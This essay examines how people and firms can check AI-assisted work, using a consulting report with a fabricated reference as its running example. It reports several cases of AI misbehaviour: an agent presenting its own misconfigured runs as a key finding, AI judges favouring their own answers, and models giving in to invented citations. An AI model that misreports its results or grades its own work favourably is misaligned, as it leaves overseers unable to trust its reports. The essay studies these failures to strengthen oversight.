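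In everyday use, chatbots often appeal to authority without linking to a source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 exchanges from 2023 to 2025 in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. The chatbot appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9 per cent of its answers, but gave a web address in only 1.33 per cent. The saved conversations may lack some links that users saw on screen. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of the exchanges, but the records do not show whether they checked elsewhere.

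Speakers' fear of being caught probably protects listeners more than listeners' skill at spotting lies does. Sperber and colleagues report that people are bad at detecting lies from behaviour, even after training. But a speaker who repeatedly misleads the same people may face consequences later. An analyst who made up reference 12 themselves would risk their job, whereas the agent has nothing at stake. The agent presumably does not intend to deceive anyone, but this may reassure users more than it should. On Sperber and colleagues' account, an informant can fail the test of benevolence through indifference to the truth as well as malice, and indifference is closer to the agent's case.

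Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, has argued that people are much harder to deceive than is commonly thought. Kubsch accepts this for human speakers, who face consequences when their confidence turns out to be unjustified. But a model trained toward what readers prefer sounds like a trustworthy speaker without the accountability that makes sounding that way informative in people. This is a plausible explanation, but Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet tested vigilance as a measured disposition, especially where an AI is confidently wrong. People can also learn from a source's errors. In research that Kubsch cites, they preferred a confident source only until an error showed that its confidence was unwarranted. The supervisor can learn this way only by discovering errors, for example by opening a reference and finding that it is false.

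Judging the content still works, though less well than with a human author. A system that generates likely text will tend to generate claims that fit what readers already believe. Reference 12 raises no suspicion because a study like it could easily exist, and an omitted study gives readers no claim to compare with their beliefs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call it "Epistemia" when plausibility replaces evaluation and people feel they know something without having judged it. They contrast search engines, which returned documents and left users to judge them, with generated answers, which merge the documents into a single text. In 2010, Sperber and colleagues thought people's reliance on Google was not entirely blind, partly because users could still be vigilant about the pages it ranked. Readers of a generated report can't do this unless they open the sources.

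### Trusting an AI or only relying on it

Philosophers usually treat trust as reliance plus something more. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) repeats Annette Baier's example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular walks as a clock. If he slept in one day, they might be disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, uses feelings of betrayal to distinguish trust from reliance. Aisha relies on her car and is disappointed when it won't start, but she could feel betrayed by a friend who promised to drive her and didn't.

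Sceptics conclude that nobody can really trust an AI. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues, following Baier, that trust depends on the other party's goodwill, which AI systems do not have. It also describes a view on which relying on someone means predicting what they will do, while trusting them means judging that they ought to do it. The supervisor can predict that the agent will usually cite real articles, but it would be odd to say that the agent owes the supervisor real ones. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defends a broader use of "trust", closer to everyday speech, but accepts the sceptics' warning that talk of trustworthy AI can encourage people to see it as human.

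*Caveat Usor*, whose title means "let the user beware", takes a position in between. It agrees that some forms of trust require motives or a moral status that current AI systems lack, but it adopts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude. A climber can trust a rope in this sense, and a supervisor trusts an agent in the same sense once they stop asking whether its references are real. This sense seems more useful for AI-assisted work, because a supervisor could agree with the sceptics that they merely rely on the agent and still sign the report without opening any of the references.

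*Caveat Usor* argues that users should never trust an AI blindly, however well designed it is. They should be ready to stop trusting it unquestioningly when signs of malfunction appear. This readiness does not involve actively looking for such signs, which the paper considers incompatible with trust. But reference 12 gives no sign of malfunction, so a supervisor could follow this advice perfectly and still sign the report. To catch errors of this kind, the firm needs checks that happen whether or not anything looks wrong.

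Levy's article, which is about trust between people, gives the fullest defence of the claim that trust is incompatible with actively searching for deception. Levy discusses three authors who sent 20 hoax papers to academic journals and had seven accepted, and a neuroscientist who ran a Twitter account for an anthropology professor who did not exist. Levy disagrees with the many people who thought the victims should have been more suspicious. Levy argues that trust can survive background monitoring that people barely notice themselves doing, but not deliberate checking. For example, a parent who installs cameras to watch a friend babysit does not trust that friend. Deliberate suspicion also tends to grow, because evidence about character is ambiguous and friendliness can look like manipulation to someone looking for it. Levy adds that much of the extra suspicion would fall on speakers whom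 people already believe too little because of prejudice.

Few of these costs arise when someone checks an AI. The agent takes no offence, and whether an article exists is much less open to interpretation than whether a friend is sincere. Levy's advice also applies only to people in networks that filter out deception well, and only until fraud becomes so common that trusting does more harm than good. An analyst could still take it personally when the supervisor opens every reference, but the supervisor can reduce that risk by treating everyone's AI-assisted reports the same way.

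### Testimony or an instrument reading

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of evidence an AI's output is. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses Miranda Fricker's distinction between an informant and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. People check a thermometer for calibration, not honesty. They challenge an informant, ask how the informant knows, and take retractions seriously.

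Most definitions of testimony exclude AI. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, explains that testifying usually requires an intention to communicate, which current systems probably lack. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that AI lacks a speaker who assumes responsibility. Training on text gives a model the products of human testimony but not a testifier's standing. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that if machines cannot be held responsible, this affects when their outputs can count as reasons for belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go furthest, arguing that without the right intentions the outputs have no literal meaning. They still think people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from these outputs, perhaps as a tracker learns from footprints.

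By contrast, *How is "AI testimony" possible?* argues that AI can testify. As a compromise, Bell suggests that philosophers model an AI as if it were a human testifier when this helps answer a question, without claiming that it is one.

A user who treats the laboratory report as testimony should ask whether the agent is competent on this topic, ask for the evidence behind its claims and question it on doubtful points. This can expose contradictions, but every reply comes from the system being examined. The replies can also increase trust in wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

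Someone who treats the report as an instrument reading should instead find out how the system performed on similar tasks and stay within the range of those tests. The blog essay *Learning from Models* (by rodney) develops this view from Eric Winsberg's work on computer simulations. Winsberg holds that a simulation yields reliable knowledge when its users have good background knowledge and apply it skilfully. Climate scientists can question a climate model's assumptions, but most AI users know little about a system's training data or limits, and even the developers may not know all of the limits.

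Even good test results would be of limited help to the supervisor. The supervisor can use the error rates that Rao and colleagues measured to estimate how many web addresses in a list are bad, but not to identify which ones. A language model's error rate also changes with the topic and the prompt, whereas a decent thermometer is off by about the same amount from one reading to the next.

For references, the instrument view seems better, because a user who treats the AI as an instrument will test its output however convincing it sounds. This view offers little help with the report's reasoning, since instruments such as thermometers do not present arguments. Sperber and colleagues discuss the philosopher Paul Grice's remark that when a speaker presents an argument, the premises should persuade the listener, not trust in the speaker. The supervisor can likewise ask whether a study of two city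 hospitals supports a conclusion about a rural group, and the answer does not depend on whether a person or a machine drew the inference.

The hospital group is in a simpler position because the signed report, whatever the agent's output was, is testimony from a firm that can answer questions and has a reputation to lose. The group can therefore again use its ordinary cues for deciding whether to trust a source, but those cues are only as informative as the checks the firm made before signing.

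### Dividing the work of vigilance

Demanding vigilance of everyone may seem self-defeating, because nobody can assess claims outside their competence. Levy points out that a scientist who did nothing but check other people's work would still get through only a tiny part of what they rely on. Some scientific models have developed over so long that no single person can verify them. The hospital group's managers hired consultants because they could not evaluate the evidence on laboratories themselves. If vigilance meant personally assessing every claim, they would have to give up most of what they learn from others.

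Sperber and colleagues' theory does not require that, because people can also be vigilant through institutions. Professional bodies certify doctors and accountants, journals send papers to reviewers, and courts let each side question the other's witnesses. A patient who cannot judge a diagnosis can still find out whether the doctor is licensed. People who disagree but want the right answer can also divide the work. Each looks for evidence for their own side and examines the other side's arguments, which takes less effort than everyone investigating everything.

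How much this leaves for the individual to do is disputed. Levy's book *Bad Beliefs* prioritises improving the information around people. Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, reply that uncritical deference to authority is still irrational. Kubsch's account suggests a modest duty for readers who cannot judge a claim. They should take it to someone who can check it or leave the question open, rather than accept it because it sounds confident. Even a non-expert can do this, since it only requires recognising the limits of one's own knowledge.

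Dividing the work fails if each person relies on the one before. Sperber and colleagues note that agreement adds support only when people reached their views independently, and that confidence in a claim should fall as it passes along a chain. If the supervisor approves the report because the analyst seemed sure, and a partner signs because the supervisor approved it, three people have endorsed the report but at most one has checked it.

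Many users have nobody to help them check an AI's output. Kubsch contrasts a physicist, who used an AI to finish a hard calculation in two weeks and then sent the paper to a journal, with a member of the public who asks an AI about a diet or solar panels. The physicist's paper is reviewed again at the journal, but nobody else checks the AI's answer before the member of the public makes a bad decision based on it.

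If a second AI checks the work, someone still has to decide whether to accept its verdict. Kubsch calls it self-defeating to delegate that last judgement, because accepting the verdict unexamined only shifts the blind trust to the checker. In more than one million trials reported in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reliably detected fabricated statistics in isolation but treated them as valid when combining several sources. Even when a model flagged a fabrication in its reasoning, it still endorsed the source. An AI checker may therefore be more useful for examining one claim at a time than for reviewing a whole report. The supervisor can leave the references to such a tool and the laboratory evidence to a specialist, but must know before signing what each of them examined.

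## How much checking is enough

The supervisor can find out what each person or tool examined only if the firm has decided which checks the report needs. The four kinds of error in AI-assisted work suggest four checks. These should be done in order, because each takes more knowledge than the one before, and there is little point in asking whether an article supports a conclusion until someone has confirmed that the article exists.

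| Check | What the checker does | Who can do it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Looks up the authors, title and journal together | Anyone, or a program | The source may not contain the claim |
| Content | Finds the passage and compares it with the claim, including figures and qualifications | Anyone who can follow the source | The claim may not support the conclusion |
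| Inference | Asks whether the evidence, if true, supports the conclusion | Someone who knows the subject | Contrary evidence may be missing |
| Omission | Searches separately for evidence that would change the conclusion | A specialist | The specialist may miss it too |

The inference check matters even when every figure is accurate. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their output limits too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The numbers in the write-up matched the data, so a checker would have caught the mistake only by asking why so many runs were empty.

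A specialist checking for omissions should probably search the literature before reading the draft, because the draft's choice of topics may narrow the search.

### A named fact-checker

Lloyd (2025), in *Epistemic Responsibility*, proposes four standards for academic and professional writing that includes AI-generated content. Three help readers see what the AI did: a notice at the head of the work, the full prompts, and a distinct style for AI-written passages. The fourth requires a human to check that each reference is correct, that the sources support the AI's claims, and that the text neither copies nor closely paraphrases anyone else's. The checker's name and contact details appear at the head of the work, with confirmation that the check was done. The checker can be an author or a research assistant, and Lloyd holds both author and checker responsible for the result.

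Naming the checker gives the hospital group someone to ask about reference 31 and makes it harder for the analyst and the supervisor to each assume the other checked it. But a research assistant who checks references under a deadline may be blamed for decisions made higher up, so the author should stay responsible too.

Lloyd's procedure covers existence and content, and also checks for copying. A report could pass and still apply results from two city hospitals to a rural group. The procedure also requires the same work for every factual claim, regardless of what depends on it. For 40 references, this takes a day or two. For an agent's summary of public agendas from 201 local governments, it could take weeks, most of them spent on details that nobody will act on.

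### When a check is worth its cost

A firm that cannot check everything needs a way to choose. Let p be the chance that a claim contains an error, d the chance that a check finds the error if it is there, L the loss if the error reaches the client, and c the cost of the check. Without the check, the expected loss is p × L. With the check, the firm always pays c, and a fraction 1 − d of errors still get through, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The check is therefore worth making when

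p × d × L > c.

If correcting an error also costs something, the firm should subtract that from L. (American negligence law uses a similar comparison between the cost of a precaution and the harm it would prevent.)

Some invented figures show how much the answer can vary. Suppose that staff time costs £100 an hour and that 2 per cent of references are fabrications. Looking up a reference takes three minutes, which costs £5, and catches 90 per cent of fabrications. The check is worth making if a fabrication would cost more than £5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.9), or about £280, which must be true of almost any report that a client pays for. Suppose also that a specialist charges £1,600 to search for missing studies, that there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent dropped a study that matters, and that the specialist would find it half the time. That search is worth making only if the omission would cost more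 than £64,000. A hospital group planning to merge its laboratories could easily lose that much, but the publisher of a short newsletter item on the same subject could not.

The loss from an error varies greatly between claims in the same report. A supervisor with two hours for checking should spend most of them on claims that would change the advice if they were false, such as the 20 per cent saving. A false reference for a passing remark is less serious, although a client who discovers it may reasonably doubt the rest of the report.

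How much the firm checks also depends on whose losses it counts. If it considers only its own fee and reputation, it will check less than the hospital group would want, because the group and its patients bear most of the harm from a bad merger. Someone the client trusts to make the report reliable should count the client's loss too.

The rule undervalues early checks on a new tool. The firm doesn't know p until it has looked up some references, and what it learns from the first few reports helps it decide how to treat later ones.

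Even if every check is worth making, the total can exceed what the AI saved. Suppose that writing the laboratory report by hand takes 60 hours, while prompting the agent and tidying its draft takes 5. The AI has saved 55 hours before anyone checks anything. Comparing 40 claims with their sources takes 10 hours at 15 minutes each, and a specialist spends another 20 on inferences and omissions, so the firm is still 25 hours ahead. If the agent had cited 400 sources, which costs it very little, the comparison alone would take 100 hours and the firm would have done better to write the report itself. In general, using AI is a false economy when the extra checking, plus the expected loss from any extra errors that survive it, costs more than the drafting time saved. (Only the extra counts, because a human draft needs checking too.)

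A firm in this position can limit the number of sources or stop using AI for the task. Skipping the checks can't solve the problem, because each check that satisfies the rule prevents more loss than it costs. Some of the Kenyan and Nigerian workers whom Abdulhamid and colleagues interviewed had reached a similar view in 2023, and gave up on an AI draft when repairing it wasn't worth the effort.

The right amount of checking changes as models improve. On Epoch AI's work tasks, the two leading models in October 2026 met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a person still has to find and fix each mistake. But they removed a basic chart-making task from the tests because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

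### Forty references

Small error rates add up over a long reference list. Suppose that each of the 40 references has a 2 per cent chance of being a fabrication, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are real is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45 per cent, so the chance of at least one fabrication is about 55 per cent. At 3 per cent, the lowest rate that Rao and colleagues found for web addresses, the chance of at least one fabrication would be about 70 per cent.

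| Checking | Chance that a given reference is an undetected fabrication | Chance of at least one in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 55% |
| One check that catches 90% | 0.2% | 8% |
| A second, independent check that also catches 90% | 0.02% | Under 1% |
| A second check that catches half of what the first missed | 0.1% | 4% |

The last row is usually more realistic than the one above it, because fabrications that get past one checker tend to be convincing. Two people who search the same database for a title will both accept the same bogus entry. A second check is also harder to justify on cost, since there are fewer errors left to find. With the earlier figures, an independent second check pays only if a fabrication would cost more than about £2,800. If it catches only half of the remaining fabrications, the threshold is £5,000.

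Opening a sample of references is a poor substitute for opening all of them. If two of a report's 40 references are bad, a supervisor who opens ten at random will miss both 56 per cent of the time. The supervisor would have to open 31 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A sample can still give a warning. If one of the first ten is fabricated, the report is probably worse than average and the supervisor should open the rest.

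These calculations assume that errors are independent, which they often aren't. An agent that loses its notes for one section might invent five references there and none elsewhere. For the same average error rate, clustering makes a report more likely to have no errors, but the reports that do have errors contain more of them on average.

The sums also treat d as fixed, although a checker's attention falls with fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. When there are two checkers, each may take less care because of the other.

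Checks can also reject real references. If a check wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them, it will flag about two real references in a list of 40. That is more than the 0.7 fabrications it will catch on average, so someone has to look again at whatever it flags.

Finally, the table covers only fabrications. A report with an 8 per cent chance of containing one could have a much higher chance of misusing a real source. The chance of an omission can't be calculated this way, because there is no list of omitted items whose probabilities could be multiplied.

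### AI systems as checkers

Software can check whether references exist with almost no human effort. A program that looks up titles in a library database doesn't rely on a language model's judgement of what sounds plausible, so its mistakes are largely independent of those made by the agent that wrote the report. Rao and colleagues' simple link checker brought dead links below 1 per cent. Such a checker will miss a real link attached to the wrong case, and it may flag a genuine article that the database lacks, but it leaves people with far fewer references to examine.

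Comparing a claim with a passage requires some understanding of both, so a person or a language model has to do it. A model costs little to run, but its d may be low if it shares blind spots with the system that wrote the draft. If a model's training left it with a false association between two hospitals, another copy of the model will probably miss the error in the resulting claim.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested how models judge their own answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with no indication of which model had written each one. Because a model's own answer might really be better, the study compared the rank it gave that answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. On average, models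 ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other models did, and all eight showed the bias. It appeared with and without a scoring guide, and was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients.

The other seven judges were also models, so their average could be wrong where a model was right about its own answer. The result should still worry a firm that uses the same model to write and to check. A model that is wrong about a drug may put the error into its answer and then approve the answer for the same reason.

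Models may also undervalue human work. Ansari and colleagues describe research by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which AI judges favoured AI-written clinical answers over human ones. The preference seemed to depend mostly on the answers' length and language, and in one experiment long answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions. An AI checker with this preference might choose the agent's paragraph over a specialist's correction. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could worsen it.

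In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies overstated how much models favour their own answers. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to judge answers to it, and may choose its own by guessing. To test this, they replaced the model's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured how often the model still chose the replacement. Across 16 mostly older models, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the apparent bias.

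Guesswork alone can't explain the bias Ansari and colleagues found, because models that ranked answers at random would average zero on their measure. The models seem to have some real preference, or at least a shared tendency to favor certain answers. But the uncertainty that Roytburg and colleagues describe is already a problem for the firm, because it implies that a model is a weak checker on the questions it tends to get wrong.

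An AI checker also has to respond sensibly when someone disputes its verdict. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, had simulated users challenge seven models, both when the models were right and when they were wrong. Some users cited a source that the model couldn't open. The source was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. These citations made five models more likely to give in and four worse at telling valid corrections from false ones. Only the GPT-6 models made this distinction well. Telling the models to change an answer only on verifiable evidence mainly affected how likely they were to give in, and made just one better at the distinction. A checker that can't open the sources might therefore count an invented reference in a claim's favour, and telling it to be strict probably won't help much.

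It seems sensible, then, to give an AI checker the source itself and to choose a checker from a different developer than the model that wrote the draft. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families. The firm can also measure d by planting 20 known errors in an old report and counting how many the checker finds.

Comparing the errors that two checkers find gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one finds six errors, the other finds five, and three of these are the same. The second checker found half of the first one's six, which suggests that its five errors are about half of all the errors, or about ten in total. Together they found eight, so about two remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. The method assumes that the checkers miss errors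 independently. If the checkers share blind spots, more than two errors probably remain.

### A proof that nobody has to read

Mathematics has checkers that catch virtually every error in a proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, recently passed such checks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that every step in a formal proof must be checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do this because there are far too many steps for a person. Someone reading 100 lines an hour, 40 hours a week, would need about 80 years to finish Alpöge's proof.

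The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts review.) They had confirmed four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it as part of Mathlib.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported compiling it and getting the same exported proof.
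- The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages.

This is much closer to true independence than two analysts searching the same database. It was needed because Lean had contained a bug that could have let a false proof through, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof have formal proofs of their own reliability, which take set theory for granted and show that no false proof can get past them. Sutherland used an AI tool, Claude Code, to run many of the checks (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Nobody has to trust that tool's judgement, because anyone with a large enough computer can run the same checkers.

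People still have to vet the statement. Lean can confirm that the code proves a theorem, but not that the theorem is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statements to read in the release, or 24 with the list of axioms. The central statement is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, except those at negative even numbers. Without that exception the statement would be false, because the function is zero at −2.

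Experts have found problems even in statements this short. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary value there. David Loeffler's first formal version of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude the number 1, and two other mathematicians pointed out that the statement would be trivially false if the arbitrary value were zero. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission did not make the statement false.

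Xena gives a simpler example in an apparent statement of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so this is false when a, b and c are all zero. Lean would accept the statement as meaningful but reject any proof of it. However, Lean would accept a proof of a true statement that is weaker than the one readers have in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. In around 38 of the 290 results with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a problem open since 1960, but its main formal result was only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who heard that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code covered the main claim.

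Formal statements can also be long. The essential definitions for a recent computer-checked classification of finite simple groups run to about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult definitions.

The people who certified Alpöge's proof can answer for it without having read it, because they can name each check and explain how to repeat it. Xena's author applied the same standard when Anthropic asked for an opinion on 13 million lines of code formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, so Xena's author made no claim until Anthropic provided a machine with enough memory to compile the code. A supervisor who signs the laboratory report should also be able to explain which checks it passed, and should refuse to sign if the checks have not been done.

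These methods are spreading beyond famous problems. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to formalise mathematics but warn that doing it badly would at best waste resources, and would more likely do lasting damage.

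### Work without a proof checker

No program can certify the laboratory report in the same way, because no set of axioms implies that a merger will save money. Judging whether it will depends on what happened at other hospitals and how closely they resemble this one. A program can still check some parts of the report exactly, by recalculating a total, rerunning an analysis on the same data, or searching a document for a quotation.

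The firm can enlarge this part by changing what it asks the agent to produce. If it requires an exact quotation and page number for every claim, a program can confirm that each quotation appears in its source, and the supervisor can compare it with the claim in perhaps one minute instead of 15. For 40 references, that reduces ten hours of work to 40 minutes. A quotation can mislead out of context, so the supervisor should still read the surrounding pages for the claims the advice depends on.

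Software has better automatic checks than consulting reports do, but they are far from proving that a program is correct. Tests compare a program's behaviour with what programmers expect, so they reveal only the faults the programmers thought to test for. Zhao, Li and Zhang (2026), in *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use*, point out that a user can generate a working program without understanding how it handles errors or how to maintain it. Their audit first defines the requirement and the limits of the problem, then turns to the evidence and practical tests. It also calls for logs and a way to return to an earlier version. The paper supports this theoretical proposal with argument rather than trials.

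It makes sense to start with the requirement for the laboratory report too, because the question plays much the same role as the formal statement in Alpöge's proof. An agent could provide 40 perfect references and still answer the wrong question. Before the agent starts, the analyst and the client can write a page that settles whether a "saving" means a lower cost per test or a smaller total budget, how many years it covers, and whether the hospital group also wants to know if patients will wait longer. This takes far less work than correcting a misunderstanding afterwards.

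Omissions are harder to deal with. A valid proof stays valid whatever else mathematicians discover, so the people who certified Alpöge's proof did not have to search for contrary evidence. But a single good study of late urgent results could overturn the case for a merger, even if every claim in the report is true. The firm therefore still needs a specialist to look for such studies. It can measure how well someone checks references by planting false ones, but measuring how well a specialist finds missing evidence is much harder, because nobody knows how much there is to find.

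## Whether people can check AI output reliably

The value of any check depends on d, the chance that the checker finds an existing error. A program that looks up titles works equally well all day, but people miss more errors as they get bored and come to trust machines that are usually right. Psychologists had measured both effects long before language models existed.

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped twice as far as usual, a task similar to watching a radar screen for a faint signal. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin uses it to explain the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots did not monitor the engine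 instruments for several minutes.

Automation bias also affects people who are alert. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both automation bias and complacency to how people divide limited attention. People with several things to watch tend to neglect whichever one a machine seems to be handling.

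Htin also cites a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, in which a robot guided people through a building before a fire alarm went off and artificial smoke filled the corridor. All 26 participants then followed the robot, although half had seen it make navigation errors minutes earlier. Some may have assumed that an emergency robot could find the exits better than they could, or guessed that the fire was staged.

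Expertise only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

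### What workers report

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. They described 936 real tasks and said they had thought critically in 59 per cent of them. They were less likely to say so when they were confident the AI could do the task, and more likely when they were confident they could do it themselves.

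The survey can't establish that confidence in AI makes people think less. A worker might trust the AI with a task because the task is easy, and easy tasks need less thought. Self-reports are also a poor way to measure automation bias, because people who don't notice that an answer is wrong won't report accepting it. When participants described how they checked, 114 mentioned comparing the answer with outside sources, but only 23 mentioned assessing the sources the AI had cited. Others may have done so without mentioning it.

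Programmers may not act on their stated views of AI. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites a 2025 industry survey in which 46 per cent of developers distrusted AI output and 33 per cent trusted it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research by Ji and colleagues in which developers skipped critical review and rated AI-written code as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. These may have been different developers, but a firm still should not assume that staff who say they distrust AI will check its work.

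### Trials with wrong advice

The best evidence on measured performance comes from doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

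If the planted errors affected only the three altered cases, the gap on those cases would be about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that flawed advice was worse than no advice. Some of the gap may reflect the good advice the other doctors received on those cases.

Other researchers have studied errors that the models made on their own. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. A control group had no AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning.

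*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of CORA, a system built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout that searches medical texts and cites them. Each of 46 dermatology doctors first answered 16 questions alone. They then read CORA's answers, judged whether the cited sources supported those answers, and could change their own answers.

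*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-4o in ordinary practice at 16 Kenyan clinics between July and September 2024. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 visits and found potentially harmful advice in 115.

| Study and condition | How often clinicians went along with wrong or harmful advice |
|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues, single diagnosis | 31% |
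| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, list of five diagnoses | 80% |
| Chanda and colleagues, no citation seemed to support the answer | 8% (2 of 25) |
| Chanda and colleagues, a citation seemed to support the answer | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Agweyu and colleagues, ordinary visits | 58% (67 of 115), fully or partly |

These rates are not strictly comparable. Some of the radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis without help, whereas Chanda and colleagues counted only cases in which the doctor's first answer was right. Clinicians in the Kenyan clinics only partly followed 42 of the 67 harmful recommendations, and follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

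On average, AI still helped. With CORA, doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI. But a firm can learn little from these averages about how often its staff catch the AI's mistakes.

Chanda and colleagues' finding about citations matters most for the laboratory report because their doctors did something like a content check. They looked at a source, judged that it supported the answer, and then usually gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers seemed to have support, so those questions may have been harder. It was also reasonable to give weight to citations, since CORA was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of the doctors rating a question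 found a supporting source, and 65.8 per cent of the time when they did not. But a supervisor who opens reference 31 and sees a paragraph about savings might feel reassured too soon.

A trial of AMIE, Google's medical AI system, was more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of AMIE's responses. The cardiologists usually identified the hallucinations, and they made fewer errors overall when they worked with AMIE. The 6.5 per cent comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it probably leaves out any hallucinations they missed. Even so, the trial suggests that people can supervise these systems fairly well within their own field.

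The evidence on lawyers and programmers is less direct. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study of about 100 law students, in which those who used AI to summarise legal sources did 50 to 70 per cent better than those who did not. At the end, all the students revised a memo with AI, and some of the strongest memos got worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* adds that the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro and that the students had 20 minutes for the revision. Nobody had planted errors, but some students evidently accepted changes they should have rejected.

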